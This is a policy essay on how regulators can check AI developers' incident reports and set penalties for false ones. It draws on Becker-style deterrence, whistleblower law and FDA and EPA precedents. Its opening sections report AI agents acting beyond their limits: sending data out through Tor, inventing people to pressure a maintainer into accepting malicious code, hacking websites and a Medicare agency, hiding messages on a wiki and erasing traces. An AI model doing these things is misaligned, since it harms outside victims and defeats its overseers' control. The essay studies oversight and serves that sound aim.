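In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing seven models' hacking skills on simulated computer networks. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. One agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour and then searched every transcript. AISI's *Incident Report* gives 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs:

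| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

A developer's incident report rarely includes the table's second column. Without it, a reader can't tell whether 19 actions came from a hundred runs or a million. The count also depends on the unit. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, so a company could truthfully report the same events as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident. The runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

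The 8% does not apply to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI was also reporting partly on its own mistakes. It detected the behaviour three days after it began, and only because general security software flagged the traffic.

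The second record came from third-party websites. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studied urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats and publishes the results. AI agents had been using it to fetch pages they couldn't reach directly. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) describes a request on 6 March for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The agent first asked for the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. The earliest activity reported before this study dated from May. Weaker evidence of such activity goes back to November 2025.

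Transluce also found that agents tried three times in May and June to hack providers of public data, although their tasks had nothing to do with hacking. It linked two of the attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed were its own. The March request's link to OpenAI is less certain. Similar activity continued until at least 16 September, about a month after OpenAI announced tighter controls, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026).

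Other outsiders soon found more evidence. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding new sites where agents had gathered. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a Portuguese web archive to find two more failed hacking attempts, one against the US Department of Education. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, counted 55 targeted websites between March and September and found signs that agents had tried to erase records of what they did.

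Public traces are incomplete, as Transluce acknowledges. It found no sign that the three hacking attempts had succeeded. But on the day Transluce published, the Australian government announced that OpenAI's agents had got into an agency holding Medicare data, read non-public information and gained write access to its file servers. The intrusion happened in June, and Australia says OpenAI told it only on 10 September. OpenAI said it was in touch with Australia and that its agents had taken actions it did not intend. A regulator needs both web archives and victims' accounts, because here the archives better established when the activity began and the victim knew more about the damage.

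The delay doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the company says it will need months to review petabytes of agent logs and has been notifying dozens of third parties. It may not have known about the Australian intrusion much earlier, and outsiders can't check that without seeing its logs.

### Logs, cloud providers and victims

The developer's own logs are the closest thing to the camera on the boat. A law could require developers to keep complete logs of their agents' actions for, say, five years, on systems that the agents can't alter, and to open them to inspectors. The developer could still delete an awkward day later, as Chubu Electric overwrote data after its regulator began asking questions. Hashes, the short fingerprints that attestation also uses, can reveal this. Each evening the developer would calculate one and send it to the regulator:

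today's hash = hash of (yesterday's hash + today's log)

The regulator learns nothing about the log's contents. But if anyone later changes a line from March, the March hash and every later one will stop matching. The method can't reveal an action that the log never recorded.

A cloud company that rents computers to a developer is in a similar position to an employer reporting a worker's wages. It knows how much computing the developer used, when, and how much data left its data centres, and it could report those totals to the regulator without reading any of the content. If a developer reports 2,000 test runs and the computing total implies 10,000, the regulator should ask about the rest. This works less well for Google and others that own their data centres, because both records then come from the same company.

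Outside evaluators should be free to report an incident directly to the regulator without the developer's permission. Victims should be able to report too, and SB 53 already requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. But most victims don't know which company's agent attacked them, and Hugging Face didn't when it announced its intrusion. Its first automated scan also found only a quarter of the secrets that a later analysis recovered, so victims' early reports need updating as well. Requiring developers to notify victims within a few days of identifying them would help, because victims could then tell the regulator if the developer's report was wrong.

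Regulators can also use outsiders' discoveries to estimate how complete a developer's reports are:

share of incidents reported ≈ incidents on both lists ÷ incidents on the outsiders' list

If outsiders find 20 incidents and the developer had already reported eight of them, it has probably reported about 40% of its incidents. If it reported 80 in all, there may have been around 200. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking fish and seeing how many turn up in a later catch, and the method fails if some fish are easier to catch than others. Incidents that leave public traces are probably easier for the developer to notice too, in which case the true share reported would be below 40%.

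### Why a random tenth isn't enough

Random inspection works on fishing boats partly because crews discard fish on most trips. AI incidents can be far rarer. If one run in 1,000 contains an unreported incident, an inspector who reads 3,000 random runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). But when Anthropic first searched its cybersecurity tests, it found three incidents in 141,006 runs. An inspector reading runs at random would have needed to read about 89,000 of them, or 63%, for the same chance.

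Inspectors should concentrate on the riskiest runs, such as those with internet access or with filters switched off. They should also sample the alerts that the developer dismissed, where mistakes are likely to be much more common than in the whole archive. Finally, they should take a small random sample of the whole archive, which can expose a category of runs that the developer forgot. Anthropic missed its fourth incident because it forgot such a category.

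A regulator could also test the search by planting 50 invented incidents in a copy of the logs. If the developer's monitoring tools find 45, they miss about one in ten, at least among incidents like the planted ones. But that figure applies only to what the monitors read. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors read 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed.

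### Employees who know that a report is wrong

Employees are often the only people outside management who can compare what happened with what the company filed, and they expose a substantial share of corporate fraud. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk would violate the act.

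Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes safety researchers, but it may not include an engineer who maintains the servers and notices agents leaving each other messages. A contractor hired to review logs is not covered. California's general whistleblower law protects most other employees who report a suspected violation of law, but it offers less protection to someone worried about a danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule.

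The list of recipients is also narrow. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate. It doesn't name the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and is the obvious place to send a correction, so an employee who sent one there would have to rely on the general law. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

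Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly updates to the company's officers and directors. The few employees who are covered have strong protection against retaliation. If one of them sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

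The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office also accepts anonymous tips. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees throughout the United States.

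None of these measures pays a reward. A Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Copying that formula into SB 53 would achieve little, because 30% of its maximum penalty is only $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in shares at risk at OpenAI. A reward for AI employees would need a fixed minimum or would have to come from much larger fines.

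### Signatures and corrections

Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed American company have had to sign its financial reports, and knowingly signing a false one can lead to prison. The evidence that this makes the reports more accurate is weak. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that investors hardly reacted when the SEC first ordered executives at hundreds of large companies to certify their accounts under oath in the summer of 2002. Investors' reactions are only indirect evidence of whether the accounts became more accurate.

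An officer's signature on an AI incident report might be more useful if the certificate were worded well. An officer who certifies only that a report is true "to my knowledge" has a reason not to ask questions. At OpenAI, security leaders investigating in July didn't know what another team had noticed in May. A useful certificate would therefore name the teams the officer asked, the records the officer searched and anything the officer couldn't search. This would give prosecutors a specific statement to check and make it much harder for everyone in a large company to blame someone else's ignorance.

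The officer should also have to correct material errors found after the report is filed. SB 53 makes amendments optional, but a better rule would give developers perhaps ten days to correct an error once they discover it. The old version would stay on file, and the developer would state in the new one what changed and when it discovered the error. The same rule should cover related incidents that the developer discovers later. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had turned the wiki into a message board.

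### Three objections

Inspectors can read a developer's logs on its premises, as financial auditors do, and leave with only their notes. The logs contain customers' conversations, trade secrets and sometimes working instructions for an attack, so developers will object that they are too sensitive to share. That is a good argument against emailing them to a state office, but a weaker one against inspection. Inspectors can mostly avoid customers' conversations, since the worst incidents so far occurred in training and testing. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

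A broader duty to report could also overwhelm officials with minor incidents. OpenAI alone acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and Transluce's data contain tens of thousands of queries. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems for harmful events but want their thresholds designed around a clear goal. Developers could sensibly file a full report on any incident that reaches an outsider's systems or defeats a safeguard, and a monthly count of attempts that safeguards stopped. Lemieux and Abouzeid also want contained cases counted. The counts should be public. The FDA used to let some device makers file summaries of familiar malfunctions in a database that doctors couldn't see. It had received more than a million such reports since 2016 when Kaiser Health News exposed the practice in 2019.

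The hardest objection to answer is that honest reports invite punishment, as California's use of OpenAI's own publications in court suggests. Lower penalties for self-reporting can help, as can a separate channel for near misses. American pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally can't use these reports to punish pilots unless the reports describe a crime or an accident. But there are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so removing a company's name may not conceal which one filed a report. Regulators should at least avoid ranking companies by raw incident counts, because that would penalise those with the best monitoring.

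### A model incident report

The report below describes an invented incident in which an agent collecting data for a test broke into a university's library server. Each entry has at least one record outside the reporting team's control that could contradict it.

| Field | Example entry | Record that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and version | Unreleased model, with its fingerprint | Fingerprint filed with earlier evaluations |
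| 2. Setting | Data-collection test; web access limited to one server; filters off | Cloud provider's network settings; evaluator's copy of the instructions |
| 3. First unauthorised action | 3 March | Public web archives; the university's server logs |
| 4. Discovery | 19 March, by an automated alert | Time stamps on alerts and staff messages; employees' reports |
| 5. What the agent did, and the harm | Tried 40 passwords and copied one private file | The university's forensic investigation |
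| 6. Who was affected, and when the developer told them | One university, on 21 March | The university's own report to the regulator |
| 7. Runs and failures | 2,400 runs; safeguards stopped five attempts and missed one | Cloud provider's computing records; inspectors' sample of logs |
| 8. Monitoring | Monitors read 60% of runs and found 45 of 50 planted incidents | Regulator's list of planted incidents; logs of when the monitors were running |
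| 9. Corrections | Replaces the report of 22 March, which gave 10 March as the start | Earlier version on file; outsiders' later findings |
| 10. Officer's certificate | Head of security asked three teams and could not search deleted test logs | Interviews with those teams; whistleblowers; daily hashes held by the regulator |

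## How large must the penalty for a false report be?

Suppose a developer can gain $100 million by filing a false safety report and has a one in three chance of being fined for it. If the fine is $250 million, three developers who each file a false report will together gain $300 million and pay an average of $250 million in fines, so they still profit. The fine has to exceed $300 million to make false reports unprofitable on average, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

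### The deterrence condition

This reasoning goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice, which people make when they expect it to leave them better off than the alternatives. For a firm that keeps its gain and is indifferent to risk:

expected profit = gain − (probability of punishment × penalty)

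A false report doesn't pay if the expected profit is negative, which means:

penalty > gain ÷ probability of punishment

A firm that dislikes risk needs a smaller penalty to deter it, and a firm that enjoys gambling needs a larger one.

The one-third probability is the estimated detection rate for large frauds against investors, but a detected fraud may go unpunished. If regulators penalise only half of the cases they discover, the probability of a penalty falls to one sixth, and deterring a false report that would gain a firm $100 million takes a penalty above $600 million. The table shows the largest gain that each of two maximum penalties could deter. The second is the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, applied to a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue.

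| Maximum penalty | Punishment in one case in six | One case in three | Every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, one violation) | $167,000 | $333,000 | $1 million |
| $900 million (EU) | $150 million | $300 million | $900 million |

The last column shows that California's $1 million penalty wouldn't deter a lie worth $2 million, even if better checking let the state catch and fine every developer that lied.

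These gains are illustrative, because nobody has measured what a false safety report is worth to an AI developer. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $333,000 about every six minutes and $100 million about every 29 hours. A delayed release would cost it only part of that revenue, but avoiding even a fairly short delay would make a lie worth far more than California's maximum penalty.

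The total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer makes the same false claim in a transparency report and four quarterly summaries, California might count one violation or five, and five would still deter only gains up to about $1.7 million. The possible range is much wider under consumer law. In the OpenAI case, California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua. At that rate, one misleading statement would cost them $5,000 in total if the court counted it as a single violation, or $5 billion if it counted a violation for each of a million customers who had read it. A company can't sensibly weigh a penalty that might be a million times larger or smaller, so legislators should define what counts as one violation.

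Delay weakens penalties too. To a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a $300 million fine due in ten years is equivalent to a fine of about $116 million today. If false reports typically took ten years to come to light, the fine would have to be about $780 million to have the same effect as an immediate $300 million fine.

### Charging less for a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, extended Becker's model to firms that can turn themselves in. A firm that has already broken the rules will confess if:

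reduced penalty ≤ probability of punishment × full penalty

Suppose the lie gains the firm $100 million and the full penalty is $350 million. With a one-third chance of punishment, the firm expects to pay about $117 million if it keeps quiet. The regulator offers to charge $110 million if the firm confesses. Confessing is now cheaper than staying silent, but the lower penalty doesn't make lying attractive, because the firm still ends up $10 million worse off than if it had told the truth.

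The regulator also saves money when firms confess. Suppose 100 firms file reports, 30 of the reports are false, and the regulator investigates a third of the firms at $1 million each. That costs about $33 million. If the 30 guilty firms confess, the regulator investigates only a third of the other 70, which costs about $23 million. Confessing also benefits firms that dislike risk, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

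The regulator still has to investigate firms that don't confess, because otherwise no firm would have a reason to confess and pay $110 million. It also shouldn't set the reduced penalty far below the expected one. A developer that could confess for free might file a false report and admit it only when a journalist started asking questions.

The EPA's 1995 Audit Policy offers firms a bargain of this kind. The agency divides its penalties into a part that reflects how serious the violation was and a part that takes back what the firm saved by breaking the rules. According to EPA, a firm that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the first part, though the agency can still collect the second. The firm must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, disclose it within 21 days, usually correct it within 60, and come forward before a regulator would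 probably have found it. A firm that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction in the first part. The policy excludes repeat offenders and violations that cause serious harm. On Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, these terms would be slightly too generous for a deliberate lie, because a firm that gives back only what it gained is no worse off than if it hadn't lied.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed violations under the policy later complied better and polluted less, and that regulators shifted their attention to other firms. A working version of the study compared 688 facilities that had disclosed with about 19,000 similar ones that hadn't. After disclosure, one-off releases of toxic chemicals (from accidents, for example) fell by 20% relative to the comparison group, and inspections fell by 17%. Facilities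 with clean recent records accounted for most of the improvement, and those with recent violations showed no clear change. The facilities chose whether to disclose, so some may have been improving anyway, although the two groups' releases had followed similar trends beforehand. The facilities also reported their own release figures.

It is less clear that the policy gets firms to disclose serious violations. An earlier draft by Toffel and Short (2007), *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, reviewed the few existing studies and concluded that firms are most likely to confess when they fear getting caught, for example after a recent inspection. It also cites an argument that firms don't disclose significant violations because doing so under the policy would hurt them more than it helped. Comparisons with inspectors' findings suggest that firms typically confess to relatively minor violations, often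 a failure to file some report. The policy is therefore better evidence that discounts will get AI developers to correct small errors than that discounts will get them to confess to big lies.

Cartels are a harder test, because their members have a lot to hide. Many competition authorities treat the first member that confesses leniently and punish the rest, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined every American cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years and found a pattern consistent with leniency improving both deterrence and detection. The evidence on Europe's first leniency programme, from 1996, is weaker. Even in the United States, an estimated 80% to 90% of leniency applications arrive after the Justice Department has opened an investigation, so here too, fear of getting caught seems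 to be a major reason firms confess.

A developer that lies alone has no co-conspirators who might confess first, but its employees might report it. If it loses the discount for confessing once a whistleblower reaches the regulator, it has a similar reason to confess quickly.

### Do fines reach the people who decide?

Becker's condition assumes that whoever decides to file the false report also pays the fine, but in a company the shareholders pay it. An executive who earns a $5 million bonus for releasing a model on time may not care much about a $350 million fine that arrives after she has left. This is a good reason to add personal penalties while keeping fines, because shareholders have usually received the gain and shouldn't keep it. Fines on the company can also still affect the people who make the decision, since shareholders can make executives repay bonuses and AI developers' staff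 often own shares.

Regulators also often settle for much less than they could demand, as they did with DuPont and Southern Water. If they settled at a tenth of the EU's maximum, the $900 million penalty in the example would fall to $90 million and deter gains only up to $30 million. Raising the maximum may not help much because, as Becker points out, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. It would be better to publish a formula that starts from the firm's gain and let officials depart from it only for stated reasons.

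Larger fines can backfire, because a firm with more to lose may spend more on hiding its misconduct, which lowers the chance of punishment.

Some companies lose far more from a scandal than from the fine, as Chubu Electric and Cruise did. If being exposed as a liar would cost a developer $200 million in lost business, a fine of just over $100 million would deter the $100 million lie. But reputation can also give a company a reason to lie, because a developer whose customers would leave if they learned about a dangerous test result gains more by hiding it. Reputation therefore deters lying only to the extent that customers punish the lie itself and not just the hazard. It does very little to deter lies in confidential filings, such as the summaries of internal risks that developers send to California, because customers never see them.

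### Punishing firms for what they find

The most serious objection is that penalties for hiding known dangers may discourage firms from looking for them. Whether they do depends on how the law defines knowledge.

Suppose a developer can search its old test logs for $2 million. There is a 10% chance that they contain an incident nobody has noticed, and reporting it would delay a release and cost $20 million. On average, searching costs the developer $2 million plus 10% of $20 million, or $4 million.

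If the law punishes only firms that knew about an incident, a developer that doesn't search risks nothing, and ignorance saves it $4 million. If the law also punishes firms that should have known, because a reasonable search would have found the incident, the developer has to consider the penalty. With a fine of $150 million and a one-third chance of punishment, not searching costs an average of:

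10% × 1/3 × $150 million = $5 million

Searching is now the cheaper choice. In this example any fine above $120 million would have that effect.

One weakness of the "should have known" standard is that almost any missed warning looks obvious afterwards. Nobody has settled how much agent activity a careful AI developer should monitor. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by stating in advance what a reasonable search includes, such as reading a certain share of high-risk test runs and finding most of the fake incidents that inspectors plant in the logs. A developer that met these requirements and still missed something would face no penalty.

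The EPA's Audit Policy has a useful intermediate rule, under which the 21 days begin when any officer, director, employee or agent has "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that a violation has or may have occurred. This stops managers from pleading ignorance of what their staff had seen, without forcing the firm to search. Under a similar rule for incidents, OpenAI's reporting period would have begun in late May 2026, when one of its teams noticed agents on the internet, instead of in July.

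### Suspending review until the data can be trusted

A regulator can also threaten to deny a company what it lied to get. In 1988 a congressional committee began investigating American generic drug makers, some of which had been making illegal payments to FDA staff. Investigators eventually found that four FDA employees had accepted them and that 11 companies had falsified data in their applications. The agency responded with *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), usually known as the Application Integrity Policy.

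Under this policy, the FDA generally stops reviewing the science in a firm's affected applications until it determines whether the data are reliable. If it finds fraudulent data in an application, it ordinarily refuses or withdraws approval. To fix the problem, the firm must file a new application, not just send better data. The new application must identify what was false in the old one, and the firm's chief executive or most responsible official must certify that the new application is true.

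The firm also has to take several steps to regain the agency's trust:

- It removes everyone involved from any real authority over matters that the FDA regulates.
- It reviews its own applications with the help of outside consultants, whose reports go to the FDA at the same time as to the firm.
- It commits in writing to a plan for preventing further false data.
- It undergoes a new inspection, in which the FDA looks for positive evidence that its data are reliable.

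The staff procedures in the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy* count a pattern of errors as a wrongful act even if it results from negligence or incompetence, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it. Two errors on important matters can be enough to form a pattern. The policy can cover one application or everything from a site, depending on how far the doubts extend.

A suspension suits a firm that lied to save time, because the firm loses time. Becker's condition works in months as well as in dollars. If a false report lets a developer release its model two months early, and the chance of punishment is one third, the suspension must last more than six months to make the lie unprofitable. The regulator doesn't need to estimate the gain in money, which is the hardest part of setting a fine.

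Suspensions can last far longer than that. Hill Dermaceuticals, a skin-drug company, stayed on the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* for ten years. Eleven firms remain on the list, including Ranbaxy for a site added in 2009, and five of the 11 are out of business as far as the agency knows. Gibbs (2005), a lawyer, called the policy powerful but still relatively unknown. The list's revision history records no additions after 2011. Firms may have become more honest, or the FDA may have come to prefer other tools, so the lack of additions isn't evidence that the policy deters dishonesty.

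American states don't approve AI models before release, so they have no review to suspend. After a seriously misleading report, however, a state could still refuse to accept the developer's own evaluations and require independent tests, at the developer's expense, until an inspection showed that the developer's data were reliable again. Legislators would have to grant this power.

A regulator that licenses models could go further and withdraw a developer's permission to deploy them. For a large developer this would cost more than almost any fine, but it would also hurt hospitals, businesses and other customers that depend on the model. Officials worried about this harm will hesitate to act, and a penalty nobody expects them to use has little effect. A threat to block new releases is more credible than a threat to switch off a model people already use. Withdrawal makes sense when the false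 report concealed a danger in the deployed model, since the model would then have to come off the market anyway.

### Executives and outside monitors

Personal penalties can deter an executive who would earn a bonus from a false report. They can include repayment of bonuses, a ban from the industry and, for deliberate lies, prison. The FDA can already bar people convicted of certain crimes from working for drug companies that submit applications to it. An AI executive might find a five-year ban from safety filings and release decisions worse than a fine that the company could reimburse.

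A company could have a junior employee sign the report, or its senior people could deliberately avoid learning what is in it. Someone with power over the release should therefore sign, and personal penalties should apply to those who knew a report was false or deliberately avoided finding out. If the penalties also applied to honest mistakes, good people would refuse the job.

An outside monitor raises the chance that a second false report is discovered. If a monitor raised the probability of punishment from one third to two thirds, the fine needed to deter a lie worth $100 million to the firm would fall from $300 million to $150 million. That benefit depends on the monitor being independent of the firm. Boeing's final agreement let it choose its compliance consultant, whereas the FDA at least insists on seeing consultants' reports at the same time as the firm does. An AI regulator should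 appoint the monitor itself and charge the developer for the work.

### Do penalties change what firms do?

There is some evidence that larger penalties make firms more law-abiding. Shimshack and Ward (2008) cite research by Stafford showing that hazardous-waste violations fell after an increase in the maximum penalty. Stafford studied how firms handled waste, not whether they told the truth, and firms may respond less to penalties for lies they expect nobody to discover.

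The likelihood of punishment seems to matter at least as much as its size. Becker describes early studies of seven serious crimes across American states, in which the probability of conviction usually affected the crime rate more than the severity of the sentence did. Company executives may respond differently from people who commit those crimes, but research on pollution suggests a similar pattern. Toffel and Short's 2007 review cites two studies in which recently inspected firms were more likely to comply with rules requiring them to report their own pollution and violations. Surprise checks and pay for accuracy also made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more truthfully.

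By Becker's arithmetic, more inspections can't make up for a cap on fines as low as California's. Raising penalties costs little, so a regulator with a limited budget should first raise them to a level that could plausibly exceed the gain from a false report, and then spend its money on checking.

### A graded scheme

If late, careless and deliberately false reports all carried the same penalty, a developer that had missed a deadline would face no extra penalty for lying about the reason. Penalties should therefore rise steeply with the seriousness of the violation, and at every level a developer should pay less if it comes forward before it is caught. The figures below are illustrative and assume a one-third chance of punishment.

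| Misreport | If the developer comes forward | If someone else finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error despite reasonable checks | No penalty | No penalty, but a duty to correct it within ten days |
| Late but accurate | Half the daily charge | 0.001% of yearly revenue for each day late |
| Careless, where reasonable checks would have found the error | Hand back the gain | Hand back the gain and pay up to 1% of yearly revenue; outside monitor |
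| Knowing, including deliberate ignorance | 1.1 times the gain | 3.5 times the gain, up to 10% of yearly revenue; independent tests before any new release; personal penalties |

For the developer with $30 billion in revenue, the daily charge would be $300,000. Delaying a report on purpose, for example to release a model first, would count as knowing misreporting as well as lateness. The regulator could estimate the gain as the profit the developer earned during the time it would have lost by reporting honestly, and let the developer submit evidence for a lower figure.

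The 10% cap is more than three times the EU's maximum because a 3% cap would deter gains only up to $300 million in this example. With a penalty of 3.5 times the gain, the 10% cap would not reduce the penalty unless the gain exceeded about $860 million. If the chance of punishment were one sixth, the multiple would have to be about seven, and the cap would start to reduce the penalty at about half that gain.

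The scheme should have its greatest effect when a developer discovers its own mistake. Suppose it learns in June that a careless report in March understated a danger and earned it $100 million. If it corrects the report within ten days, it gives up the $100 million. If it says nothing, the misreport counts as knowing rather than careless, and the developer faces a one in three chance of paying $350 million and losing control of its release schedule.
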